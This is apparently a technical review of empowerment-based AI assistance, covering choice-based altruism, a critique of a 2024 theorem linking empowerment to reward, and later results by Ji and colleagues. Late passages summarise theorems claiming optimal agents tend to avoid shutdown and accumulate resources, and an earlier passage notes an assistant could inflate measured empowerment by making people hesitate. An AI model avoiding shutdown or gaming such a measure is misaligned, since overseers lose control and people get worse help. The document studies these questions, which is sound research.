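- Entropic choice is the entropy of the state after n steps, H(sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ), so likely states count for more than rare ones.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals entropic choice for n = 1 if every action reliably leads to a different state.

All three assume that the leader behaves as it normally does, so they are closer to effective than to potential empowerment. On small grids, the assistant can estimate them by recording how often each state follows each other state. It takes its own actions as given, because otherwise it could raise the leader's apparent choice just by moving unpredictably.

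Two grid puzzles show how the assistant's look-ahead affects whether it helps. In one, the leader can reach an apple only if the assistant stands on a switch that holds a door open. In the other, the apple is at the end of a dead-end passage, and the assistant only has to keep out of the way. With a high discount factor, the assistant acted correctly in both puzzles when its look-ahead was long. When its look-ahead was short, it stood in the entrance to the passage and kept the leader out, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go next.

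AvE was even more sensitive to the look-ahead. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it with look-aheads from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door only at 2 to 5 steps and left the passage clear only at 1 or 2, so it passed both tests only at 2. It failed both at 10 steps, the setting in the original code. The researchers suspect that AvE's estimate mixes the assistant's own options with the leader's.

In larger environments, they rewarded the assistant with immediate choice. In a foraging game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the assistant helped the leader about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three assistants shielded the leader from pursuers better than assistants trained on its reward, possibly because the leader's choice changes at every step, while a penalty arrives only when someone catches it. In a third test,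 which involved no movement, an assistant handed out three kinds of resources to two consumers whose tastes it did not know. About 8% of the consumers' attempts to consume what they wanted failed when the assistant's reward was entropic choice, the same as when its reward was based on their tastes, compared with 34% under random allocation.

In the foraging and tag games, however, the researchers calculated the reward directly from the leader's policy, which an assistant would not normally have access to. Immediate choice is also low for people who know what they want. Someone who steps towards the door 97% of the time has an immediate choice of 0.24 bits, and an assistant could raise this figure by making them hesitate.

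Ignoring actions causes another problem. If someone else tosses a coin to decide whether to move the person to the door or the window, discrete choice is 2 and entropic choice is 1 bit, although the person has no influence over the outcome. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that measures of reachability in general have this problem, because a state can remain accessible even when other agents do all the work of bringing it about. In a deterministic world, entropic choice and influence are equal, so the door and dead-end puzzles could not show the difference between them.

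### Why simulation was not enough

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses AvE as its main point of comparison and argues that simulating futures does not scale to complex environments. The copilots for simulated pilots trained for 500 rounds of up to 1,000 steps, so simulating ten futures per state could take five million simulations for one copilot in a simple game. A reliable simulator can also be hard to obtain. A kitchen robot cannot reset a real kitchen to its present state and try again, and a learned model of the kitchen becomes less reliable as the surroundings become harder to predict.

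Random futures also represent a person with no purpose. Suppose a straight corridor ten squares long leads to the door. A simulated person who picks one of four directions at random walks straight through it about once in a million attempts (1 in 4¹⁰), so even 1,000 random futures of ten steps will almost certainly miss the door. The assistant then estimates no benefit from removing a box at the far end, although the real person always goes that way. Variance also counts space the person never uses as much as the route they need.

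Myers and colleagues therefore had ESR learn from recorded experience instead of simulations, and it did better than AvE in more cluttered versions of AvE's grid puzzle. But unlike choice-based altruism, ESR has to observe the person's actions.

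## The 2024 theorem linking empowerment to reward

An assistant that increased people's influence would be of little use if they ended up with less of what they wanted. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* addresses this with a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a person's effective empowerment sets a minimum on the reward they obtain. As far as Myers and colleagues know, this is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. However, the published proof does not establish the theorem, because one step fails in an example with two goals and two actions. The idea behind that step does lead to a weaker inequality, which holds for a single choice.

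### The inequality and its assumptions

For any β > 0 and for γ sufficiently close to 1, the theorem states that

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time and measured in nats. J is the discounted reward that the person can expect, averaged over the goals they might have and the states they might start in. According to the paper, J lies between 0 and 1. As before, β measures how reliably the person picks the better action, and e is the constant 2.718. Rearranging gives

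J ≥ (e/β) × √E

so more influence means a higher minimum for the reward. With β = 10 and E = 0.25 nats, for example, the person's average reward would have to be at least 0.27 × 0.5, or about 0.14. The paper gives no figure for how close to 1 γ has to be.

The theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. The Q-values behind their choices take the assistant's behaviour into account, which means the person understands how the assistant will act.

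The goals must also cover the states evenly. This is like dividing one unit of reward among all the states, with every possible division equally likely. With two states, each state's share is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 25 states, the best state holds only about 15% of the reward on average, whereas in the box puzzle a single square has all of it. Myers and colleagues suggest that this spread of goals could represent uncertainty about what one person wants, a set of skills that the person might try out, or a population of people with different aims. They note that if some states were more likely to be rewarding than others, the argument would need a correction term that favours those states.

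Lastly, every state must be reachable, meaning that for some pair of policies, the person and the assistant have a positive probability of getting from the starting state to any other.

### How influence becomes information about the goal

The proof starts by considering the distant future. Suppose the person steps towards the window. That step has almost no direct effect on where they are a thousand steps later, because they have had plenty of time to go elsewhere. But it may still help an observer predict where they will be, because the person probably wants to be near the window, and someone who wants to be there will probably spend much of the future there.

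Once the observer knows the goal, the early step adds nothing. In this situation, a standard result called the data processing inequality applies: if A tells you about C only by way of B, then A cannot tell you more about C than it tells you about B. The proof therefore concludes that, as γ approaches 1,

I(action; future state) ≤ I(action; goal)

Suppose that the person is equally likely to want the door or the window, steps towards the right one 73% of the time, and is on the right side of the room 80% of the time in the far future. The early step then agrees with the later location about 64% of the time, which comes to 0.039 nats of mutual information. The step's information about the goal is 0.111 nats, so the inequality holds with room to spare. (The paper draws the chain with an arrow from the action to the goal, which looks backwards, since the goal causes the action. The inequality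 doesn't depend on the direction. It only needs the action and the far future to be independent once the goal is known.)

This step shifts the proof from how much a person's actions affect what happens to how much those actions reveal about what the person wants. Someone who chooses at random among four free squares has 2 bits of influence over the next square but reveals nothing about any goal. A long horizon removes this kind of short-term control from the calculation, leaving the information an assistant would use to infer the goal. Myers and colleagues do not ask their assistant to infer the goal, but their argument for expecting it to help depends on how well the goal could be inferred from the person's actions.

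The step also requires the direct effect of each action to fade, and reachability from the starting state does not guarantee this. Imagine a hall with two side rooms whose doors lock permanently behind anyone who enters. A person in the hall can wait there or go into either room, so every state is reachable from the start. If they pick a door at random, the choice has a large influence on the far future but gives no information about their goal, so the inequality fails. The proof needs the stronger condition that the person's situation in the distant future does not depend on where they are now.

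Habits cause another problem. Under ordinary Boltzmann rationality, a person with a given goal has a single policy, so their mistakes at different moments are unrelated. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), by Laidlaw and Dragan, instead models people with a distribution of policies, so one action can help predict the same person's later actions. Suppose some people prefer to stay on the left side of any room, whatever their goal. Because of this habit, a step to the left predicts where they will be much later, and the influence measured over the far future can exceed what the step reveals about their goal. Assuming Boltzmann rationality rules this out.

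### How far a person's choices differ from random ones

The proof next puts an upper limit on how much an action can reveal about a person's goal. If people chose at random regardless of their goals, their actions would reveal nothing. An action is informative only to the extent that choices depart from random, and the choices of someone who makes many mistakes cannot depart far from it.

Suppose the person has k actions, with values between 0 and 1. The paper's second lemma states that the entropy of a Boltzmann-rational choice among them is at least

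ln k − (β/e)²

Since ln k is the entropy of a uniformly random choice, the entropy of the person's choices can be at most (β/e)² nats lower than that of random ones. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, the person takes the better one 73% of the time. The entropy of this choice is 0.582 nats, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss, and the difference of 0.111 is within the limit of 0.135.

This lemma is correct, but the paper's argument for it is incomplete. The paper assumes that the difference from random is largest when one action is worth 1 and all the others 0, but with four actions and a small β, two actions worth 1 and two worth 0 give a larger difference. We can prove a slightly stronger limit, β²/8. As β rises, the difference grows at a rate of β times the variance of the chosen action's value. That variance is at most 1/4 because the value lies between 0 and 1, so integrating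 from 0 to β gives at most β²/8. The paper's limit of β²/e² follows because 1/8 is less than 1/e².

The lemma covers one choice, but the proof applies it to a whole sequence of actions. The proof counts the possible sequences as K × |A|, where K is the number of steps and |A| the number of actions, and takes the logarithm of that. With five actions and ten steps, this gives 50 sequences, but there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. The error would not matter if the person picked an entire sequence in a single Boltzmann-rational choice, because the lemma holds for any number of options. But the theorem describes a person who decides step by step, so the departures from random choice add up over the steps.

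*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapted the theorem to AI agents and changed this assumption. Its agent selects a whole sequence of actions with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the sequence's expected total reward. The lemma then applies directly to the sequence. However, an agent that fixes its actions in advance cannot react to what happens as it carries them out.

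### Where the proof breaks down

So far the limit on information contains only β and no reward. To bring in the reward, Myers and colleagues replace (β/e)² with

( (β/e) × (expected value of the person's actions − expected value of random actions) )²

and then drop the value of random actions, which is not negative. This leaves the square of β/e times the person's expected value. They justify the replacement by the second lemma and the fact that values are at most 1.

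These two facts do not support it. Because the values lie between 0 and 1, the advantage over random actions is at most 1, so multiplying by it makes the limit smaller. A smaller limit is a stronger claim and needs its own proof. The lemma does allow a different replacement. If all the values lie within a band of width w, the person's choices are the same as if the values ran from 0 to w, and the limit becomes (βw/e)². The formula should therefore use the spread between the best and worst actions, not the average value of what the person does.

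An independent calculation, not taken from the paper, shows that the difference matters. The person is equally likely to want the door or the window and can step towards either. The step towards the goal is worth 1, the other step is worth 0, and β = 1. The person then takes the right step 73.1% of the time, so the expected value of their action is 0.731. Averaged over the two goals, both steps are equally common, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Once the goal is known, the entropy is 0.582 nats, so the action carries 0.111 nats about the goal. The paper's third lemma would limit this to

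(0.731/e)² = 0.072 nats

which is too low. The intermediate formula, with the advantage over a random step (0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231), does even worse, since it gives a limit of 0.007 nats.

In the two-goal example, the third lemma's limit fails for every β below about 1.6. It holds for larger β because the limit grows with the square of β, while the information can never exceed ln 2. More goals make the gap wider. With four neighbouring squares, any of which may be the goal, and β = 1, the action carries 0.118 nats of information, while the limit is 0.031.

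This refutes the inference but not the theorem, since an inequality can be true even if a step in its proof is wrong. The theorem also concerns goals spread over every possible division of the reward, rather than two goals that each put all of it in one place.

The proof then uses the chain rule of information to get from one block of actions to the sum over all time. Under this rule, what a series of actions reveals about something equals the sum of what each action adds to the ones before it. But the proof applies the rule without including the states that the person sees between actions. Suppose a coin toss determines whether flipping a switch turns a light on or off, and the person sees how the coin landed. The person then knows what flipping the switch will do, but someone who knows only that the person flipped it can't tell whether the light is on. The sum of the separate influences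 can therefore exceed what the actions alone reveal.

This gap is easier to close. One can first convert each influence into information about the goal and then add up the results. The environment and the assistant have no access to the goal, so whatever they do after an action reveals nothing more about it. The sum therefore equals the information about the goal in the full record of states and actions. This works as long as the direct effects of the actions fade fast enough for their total to also become negligible.

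### The formula for the goals

A test of the theorem itself has to use the theorem's own distribution of goals, and here the printed formula causes trouble. Myers and colleagues write that

(R + 1/|S|) × 1/(1 − γ)

is uniformly distributed over all the ways of dividing one unit among the |S| states. Solving for the reward gives R(s) = (1 − γ) × share(s) − 1/|S|, where share(s) is what state s receives. The average share is 1/|S|, so the average reward is (1 − γ)/|S| − 1/|S|, or −γ/|S|. The text describes the distribution as having a mean of zero.

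The discrepancy is large over a long horizon. Each step adds at most 1 − γ in reward, for a total of no more than 1, but it also subtracts 1/|S|, for a total of 1/(|S|(1 − γ)). In a world with 25 states and γ = 0.99, the total deduction is 4, so J is at most −3. This contradicts the paper's statement that J lies between 0 and 1. The theorem also cannot hold, because √E cannot be less than a negative number. J becomes more negative as γ approaches 1, which is where the theorem should apply.

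The formula is probably a misprint, though it also appears on the project page of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and in the appendix by Song and colleagues. One natural correction is to drop the deduction, which keeps J between 0 and 1 as the paper requires. Another is to deduct (1 − γ)/|S|, which gives the mean of zero that the text describes.

A world with two rooms and an open doorway shows how much the choice matters. At each step the person decides which room to be in next, and the move always succeeds. The assistant has nothing to do. Because the person can always reach either room, no decision has permanent effects, and the world also meets the stronger condition that the proof needs. The table gives approximate results for β = 1, again from an independent calculation.

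| γ | Total influence E (nats) | Minimum reward according to the theorem | Reward J, no deduction | Reward J, mean of zero | Reward J, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.007 | −4.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.0008 | −49.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.00008 | −499.5 |

The influence is small because the person behaves almost randomly. Choosing the better room for one step adds at most 1 − γ to the Q-value, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99, so someone with β = 1 chooses it at most 50.25% of the time. Each choice also has little effect on the future state, because the process has only a 1% chance of stopping after that step, in the chosen room. Otherwise it stops after a later, nearly random choice. The future state is therefore the chosen room about 50.5% of the time, which amounts to 0.00005 nats per step and 0.005 nats over the whole horizon.

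With a mean of zero, the theorem is false in this world. The guaranteed reward is far above the actual one in every row, and the mismatch grows as γ approaches 1, because the guarantee shrinks with the square root of 1 − γ while the reward shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ itself. Without the deduction, the inequality fails at γ = 0.9, the discount factor in the paper's experiments, and holds from about 0.93 upwards (for β = 0.1, only above about 0.9993). But it holds for an unhelpful reason, which is that the person gets 0.5 by wandering between the rooms at random while the guarantee falls towards zero.

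Something similar happens in any finite world where the effects of each action fade quickly. The influence of each step shrinks with the square of 1 − γ, while the number of steps that count grows only as 1/(1 − γ), so the total tends to zero unless β grows with the horizon. Irreversible choices, such as the doors that lock, would keep the total from vanishing, but they also make the first step of the proof fail, so the theorem is least informative in the limit where its proof is meant to work.

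The result also depends on how J is defined. Myers and colleagues call the person's objective "soft", a term for objectives that include a bonus for varied behaviour, but their formulas for it contain only reward. Song and colleagues include the bonus, adding −(1/β) × ln(probability of the action) at every step. In the world with two rooms, with γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the bonus adds about 69 to J, while the reward adds at most 1 if there is no deduction. The inequality then holds easily, but this lower bound on J guarantees almost nothing about the reward, because random behaviour satisfies it.

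### An inequality that holds for one choice

It is possible to connect information about the goal to reward correctly, at least for a single decision. For a Boltzmann-rational person choosing among k actions,

D(choice‖uniform) ≤ β × (expected value of the choice − average value of the actions)

where D is the KL divergence between the person's choice and a uniformly random one. The proof takes three lines:

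1. The probability of action i is exp(β × value of i) divided by the sum of these terms over all actions. Substituting this into the divergence gives β × (expected value of the choice) − ln(average of exp(β × value)).
2. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The second term is therefore at least β × (average value).
3. Subtracting β × (average value) instead can only make the result larger, which gives the inequality.

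One more step brings in the goal. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) uses the standard fact that the mutual information between a situation and an action is at most the average KL divergence between the agent's policy and any fixed default policy. With the goal as the situation and a uniformly random choice as the default, this becomes

I(action; goal) ≤ β × (expected value of the choice − expected value of a random choice)

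In the example of the door and the window, the left side is 0.111 and the right side is 0.731 − 0.5, or 0.231, so the inequality holds. It means that a person's choices can reveal their goal only if the person is doing better than chance. Rearranging it shows that the expected reward is at least the value of a random choice plus I/β. In the example this minimum is 0.611, and the actual expected reward is 0.731.

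Now suppose a box blocks the door, so neither step helps someone who wants to go there. A person who wants the window still chooses correctly 73% of the time. The action then carries 0.029 nats of information about the goal, the average reward is 0.37, and the guaranteed minimum is 0.25 + 0.029, or 0.28. When the assistant clears the door, the information rises to 0.111 nats, the reward to 0.73 and the minimum to 0.61. Only a quarter of the increase in the minimum comes from the information, and the rest comes from random choices earning 0.5 instead of 0.25.

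This inequality falls well short of proving the theorem. It limits what an action reveals about the goal, not the action's direct effect, so it applies to measured influence only where the first step of the proof also applies. Summing it over a longer period doesn't give J either, because the right side becomes the sum of the person's advantage at each step over a random action in the same situation. With several decisions in a row, that sum is not the total reward.

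### What a minimum is worth

Even if the theorem were true as stated, increasing E would raise only the guaranteed minimum of the person's reward, and the reward itself could still fall. If β = 10, one arrangement of the room might give a total influence of 0.2 bits and guarantee a reward of 0.10, while another gives 1 bit and guarantees 0.23. An assistant that maximises influence would pick the second, even if the person would get 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, which the theorem would allow. J is also an average over goals, so even a real increase in J could leave a person with a particular goal worse off.

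The guarantee also weakens as people make fewer mistakes. For a total influence of 1 bit (0.693 nats), it is 0.23 at β = 10 and 0.023 at β = 100, and it disappears for a perfectly rational person, who should benefit most from having more options. This happens because the actions of someone who rarely errs reveal their goal even when little reward is at stake, so the same amount of information implies less reward. If the right step is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.99, a person with β = 1,000 takes the right one 99.995% of the time. Their action reveals almost a full bit about the goal, but they gain only 0.005 over a coin toss.

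When β is small, however, the guarantee is too strong to be believable for large amounts of influence. Since J is at most 1, the theorem would cap E at (β/e)², which for β = 1 is 0.135 nats, or 0.2 bits, over the entire future. If the goals are spread evenly over 25 states with no deduction, even someone who went straight to the best state and stayed there would average only about 0.15. At β = 10, the theorem would then rule out a total influence of 1 bit, because it would guarantee 0.23, which is more than that 0.15.

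*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves a related inequality that depends on rationality in the opposite way. For a single decision by a fully rational person, a version of potential empowerment cannot exceed the paper's own measure of the person's power to reach goals. As the person becomes less rational, that measure falls and the inequality stops holding. The paper compares part of its derivation to the one by Myers and colleagues. Ji and colleagues, who proved a separate minimum for potential empowerment in 2026, also stress that a minimum does not rank situations by reward.

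Whether influence and reward rise together in practice therefore has to be tested by experiment. Inspired by the theorem, Song and colleagues hypothesised that agents with more effective empowerment also earn more reward across many tasks, and they tested this on language-model agents. On web-browsing tasks, with four models and four kinds of website, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was 0.39, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. This was higher than for any of the five simpler measures they tried, such as the variety of pages visited (0.16). But on shopping sites, GPT-4o had an estimated empowerment of 0.69 bits and completed 12.8% of its tasks, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had 0.50 bits and completed 15.5%. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning about the shopping tasks, rather than of reaching the right pages.

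## When more empowerment means more reward in general

The idea that influence leads to reward predates the 2024 theorem and concerns any agent, with or without an assistant. In *Empowerment – An Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open and hadn't compared how their lives might go with and without one. Salge and colleagues suggest that people judge how prepared they would be, and propose potential empowerment as a measure of preparedness. Their AI Empowerment Hypothesis is that an artificial agent that seeks empowerment, without any particular task, will behave in ways that help with many tasks.

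They supported the hypothesis with examples, such as balancing a pole, but noted an exception when the goal is a state with little empowerment, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there. They also left open when empowerment prepares an agent for a task it is given only later. Ji and colleagues published what they call a partial answer in October 2026. They proved that influence guarantees some reward in a finite world where rewards favour no state over another, and they constructed cases outside those conditions where the guarantee fails.

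### States at the centre of what is reachable

In their theory, the agent picks a skill z (a way of behaving that it keeps to) in its starting state s₀, and each skill leads to some distribution over the future state s⁺. Its potential empowerment is

E(s₀) = max I(z; s⁺ | s₀)

The maximum covers both how each skill behaves and how often the agent picks it. Their Theorem 4.1 is the result about the smallest ball that contains everything the agent can reach:

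E(s₀) = min over q of [ max over reachable p of D(p‖q) ]

One can read q as a single forecast of where the agent will end up, made without knowing its skill. The best forecast has the smallest worst-case error over everything the agent could do. A state has high potential empowerment if even the best forecast is badly wrong about some of the agent's possible futures.

The proof treats choosing skills as choosing among reachable distributions, because a skill affects the future only through the distribution it produces. By a standard theorem, the capacity of a channel equals the smallest worst-case divergence of its outputs from a central distribution. The proof also shows that the skills that achieve this capacity lie at corners of the polytope of reachable distributions. In a finite world, each corner belongs to a policy that is optimal for some reward function, so if an agent's skills are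 as distinguishable as possible, each skill is optimal for some goal.

The centre in this sense can depend on what the agent has as well as where it is. Ji and colleagues put an agent at the bottom of a hallway in a five-by-five grid, with a key at the top that gives access to the areas on either side. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment fetched the key first and then walked to the middle of the grid, because it could reach more futures from there with the key than without it.

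Their Lemma 4.2 expresses the same quantity as time saved. Suppose the person in the room wants to reach a particular one of four neighbouring squares. If they pick a step at random on each attempt, and return to the start after each failure, they need four attempts on average. If they commit to the right step, they need one. The logarithm of this ratio, log₂(4/1), is 2 bits, which equals their potential empowerment. In general, potential empowerment is the largest achievable average of

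log(expected attempts with random skills) − log(expected attempts with skill z)

This restates the definition exactly, because the expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the probability of success. It counts attempts from the same starting point, not steps. The researchers also define a variant in which the agent continues from wherever it stopped and picks a new skill there. This variant measures progress within a single journey and still makes sense in continuous spaces, where the chance of hitting any exact point is zero.

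They use the lemma to explain why doorways are empowering: someone standing in a doorway has to commit to one side to get anywhere quickly. Doorways are not part of the lemma, so the evidence that they are empowering comes from eight-by-eight grids with a wall across them. With γ = 0.95, empowerment was highest at the gap in the wall, whether the gap was in the middle or in a corner. With γ = 0.5, a gap in the corner was too far from most squares to matter, and empowerment was highest in the middle of each half.

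### A guarantee for goals that are not yet known

Theorem 4.3 connects influence to reward. The agent stands in s₀ with a set of skills, learns its reward function, and chooses the skill with the highest expected reward. Its average result is

J(s₀) = E over r of [ max over z of E[ r(s⁺) | z ] ]

Each state's reward r(s) is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0. If the theory treats all N states alike, each draw has variance N. With this scaling, splitting one state into two, each visited half as often, does not change the distribution of the agent's total reward. Since rewards average zero, an agent with only one skill would have J = 0, so J measures what the agent gains from having a choice of skills.

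The theorem states that for any set of skills, and for any frequencies with which the agent might pick them,

J(s₀) ≥ I(z; s⁺ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.80

The denominator is about 2, so the gain from choosing is at least about half the influence in nats. The proof has three steps:

1. The best skill is at least as good as the better of two options: some particular skill z, or a random pick among all the skills. Both options are worth zero on average before the agent knows the reward, so the better of them is worth half the average gap between them.
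2. The gap follows a normal distribution. Its spread is the distance between the futures that z leads to and the average futures, with each state's squared difference multiplied by N. This gives J ≥ distance/√(2π) for every skill.
3. Mutual information cannot exceed c times the root-mean-square of these distances. This follows from a known limit on KL divergence and from the inequality ln(1 + x) ≤ c√x.

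Every step of this proof is valid, which is not true of the 2024 proof. The result also does not require γ to approach 1 or the person to make mistakes at a particular rate.

In the earlier example of four neighbouring squares, if boxes leave only two squares free, the person's influence is 1 bit (0.69 nats). The theorem then guarantees a gain of at least 0.17 standard deviations of the reward on a square. The actual gain is 0.56, the average of the larger of two random draws. With all four squares free, the guaranteed gain is 0.34 and the actual gain is 1.03, so an assistant that clears the boxes raises both gains.

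The guarantee is weak in large worlds. If the agent can go straight to any of N states, the guaranteed gain is ln N/(2.02√N) standard deviations, which peaks at about 0.36 when N is 7 and then falls. With 10,000 states, the guaranteed gain is 0.05, although the agent would actually gain 3.85. In small experiments, Ji and colleagues also found that the bound loosened as the number of destinations grew and tightened when the agent's actions led more reliably to their targets.

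### Where more influence brings less reward

Like the 2024 theorem, Theorem 4.3 gives only a minimum, so it does not rank states by reward. Ji and colleagues show this with two starting states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two places without fail, which gives it 1 bit of influence. From the second, it can aim for any of three places but gets there only 77% of the time, and otherwise lands in one of the other two. This gives it only 0.57 bits of influence, but the second state scores higher on the researchers' measure of adaptation, at 0.95 against 0.80.

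This comparison depends partly on scaling, because the variance of each reward is 3 in the three-place example and 2 in the other. If both starting states belonged to the same world, with equal variance everywhere, the first would be slightly better (0.56 against 0.55 standard deviations). But the researchers' conclusion holds even on this common scale if the agent reaches its target 80% of the time. The second state then has less influence than the first (0.66 bits) but a larger gain (0.59 standard deviations), because the best of three places has a high enough expected reward to make up for occasional misses.

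The mismatch between influence and reward has no limit in continuous worlds. In the construction, the agent can reach any of K places in one step and then stays there forever. Its influence is γ × log K, which grows without limit as K does. In Proposition G.2, all K places lie within a ball of radius ε. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. Suppose a person can put a cup down on any of a thousand distinguishable spots, all within a centimetre of the same point. With γ = 0.9, they have almost 9 bits of influence. If their reward changes by at most 1 per metre, choosing the best spot over the worst gains them less than 0.02.

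Theorem 4.3 does not conflict with this, because it assumes that each state's reward is independent of the others. Two spots a millimetre apart could then have entirely different rewards, which is rarely how real preferences work. The variance that Du and colleagues used in place of empowerment would be almost zero for the thousand spots, since it measures how far apart outcomes are.

The same problem appears in finite worlds when some goals are more likely than others. Ji and colleagues describe the spread of possible rewards with a covariance matrix, and show that the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the pattern of rewards that varies least (Proposition H.1). If some pattern never varies, such as "door good, window bad", the guarantee is zero. They also show that, for any amount of influence, there is a world and a range of rewards for which the actual gain is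 zero, because the rewards vary but are always equal across the places the agent can choose between (Proposition H.2).

An assistant that looks helpful could easily create such a situation. Suppose a person is in a hall that leads to a kitchen, a garden and 14 empty storerooms. They are equally likely to want the kitchen or the garden, and they never want a storeroom. The kitchen is open, a box blocks the garden door, and the storerooms are locked. The assistant has time to either move the box or unlock the storerooms.

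| What the assistant does | Person's potential empowerment | Chance that the person can reach their goal | The same chance if all 17 places were equally likely goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 50% | 12% |
| Moves the box | 1.58 bits | 100% | 18% |
| Unlocks the storerooms | 4 bits | 50% | 94% |

An assistant that maximises potential empowerment unlocks the storerooms, which would be right if every place were an equally likely goal. Effective empowerment over a single step favours neither unlocking the storerooms, since the person never enters them, nor moving the box. Standing still counts as an outcome, so a person who waits in the hall when they can't get to the garden has 1 bit of effective empowerment, the same as if the door were clear.

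To get the right answer, the designer has to include some information about what people want. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Empowered Agents* by limiting which variables count. In a version of the survival game Crafter, they counted only the agent's influence over its inventory. Otherwise the agent could have gained empowerment from precise control over its own health, including by learning to make itself less healthy. With this restriction, agents learned to make tools, and to build shelters at night when enemies appeared. The choice of inventory was sensible, but it came from people who knew what is useful in the game. Tarsney (2025) similarly concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

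### Why reward-seekers tend to keep options open

A better-known result also connects options with reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power directly in terms of reward:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the value of state s under the best possible policy for a reward function R, and the average is over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result finite over long horizons. If each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of k states to settle in has a POWER of k/(k + 1) in the long run, or 2/3 for two states.

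POWER therefore needs no separate theorem to connect it to reward, but it needs a distribution of goals. In the hall, POWER favours moving the box only if that distribution is based on the person's real goals. Turner and colleagues stress this sensitivity and note that a suitable distribution can give even a dead end the highest POWER. They also criticise the original form of empowerment because it can alternate between two values as the number of steps switches between odd and even. Ji and Myers avoid this by using a random stopping time, which averages over horizons.

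Their main theorems are about which actions are optimal. Suppose one action leads to a region with at least as many possible futures as another, in the sense that swapping the names of some states turns the second set of futures into part of the first. Suppose also that the agent has no other way into either region. Then, for any reward function, if we consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second. A related theorem for agents that maximise average reward implies that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being shut down, because a switched-off agent has only one future. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

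These theorems describe agents that choose their own actions to pursue a known reward, so they do not show that a person gets more reward when someone else gives them more options. Even for a single agent, gaining power can waste time. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to a place with three possible destinations and a POWER of 3/4, and another leads to a place with only two of those destinations and a POWER of 2/3. Yet the second route is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the first is a detour unless the third destination is the best one. An assistant that always took people along the first route would delay most of them.

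Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a criticism of the theorems that applies equally to the storerooms. He imagines adding "Dreamland" to an agent's world, a large network of nearly identical states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reassignments of reward. If one replies that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally and so would not be drawn in, then the number of states no longer indicates what agents will do, and the same doubt applies to the argument about shutdown. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were reassigned. Likewise, an assistant serves a person with particular wishes, and most reassignments of those wishes don't match what any real person wants.

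The theorems also do not show how a power-seeking agent would affect other people. Turner and colleagues write that nobody yet formally understands when such agents tend to disempower others, and contrast this with earlier experiments in which agents that maximised a person's empowerment were helpful.

### From one agent to a person with an assistant

The guarantee from Theorem 4.3 carries over to assistance in one respect. If the assistant follows a fixed policy, it is part of the person's environment, and the theorem applies to the person as it would to any single agent. The skills can be whatever ways of behaving the person has. The proof requires only that each skill leads to some distribution over future states, so a skill can even be a single action followed by the person's usual behaviour. The theorem then covers the kind of influence that Myers and colleagues measure, provided that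 this usual behaviour does not depend on the person's goal. If it does, part of the measured influence is only information about what the person wants.

But the theorem assumes the person is already in s₀, and doesn't cover how they get there. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, a single agent uses one policy to reach states from which many skills are available and a second to carry out one of those skills. With an assistant, this work is split: the assistant moves boxes or opens doors, and the person decides what to do next. J does not include any time or reward the person loses on the way to s₀. The theorem also gives the assistant no reason to let the person leave a central state for a less central one, which reaching a goal often involves. In Lunar Lander, for example, the copilot hovered when the player wanted to land if its empowerment bonus was too large.

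The person must also know how to use the options. J is calculated as if they pick their best skill as soon as they know what they want. Turner and colleagues show why this matters with an example that has two branches. On the left, half of the actions lead to one destination and half to another. On the right, two destinations each require one particular action out of an enormous number, and every other action leads to a third. An all-knowing agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has not discovered the two rare actions still gets 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right. Similarly, a person could almost certainly win the lottery if they knew which ticket to buy, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win it. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER based on the policy that an agent would actually follow for each reward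 function.

Song and colleagues observed something similar in language-model agents. They made the Tower of Hanoi puzzle harder by going from three disks to five, which increases the number of possible arrangements from 27 to 243. The agents became worse at reaching intended arrangements, and their effective empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum. Their average reward closely followed this decline.

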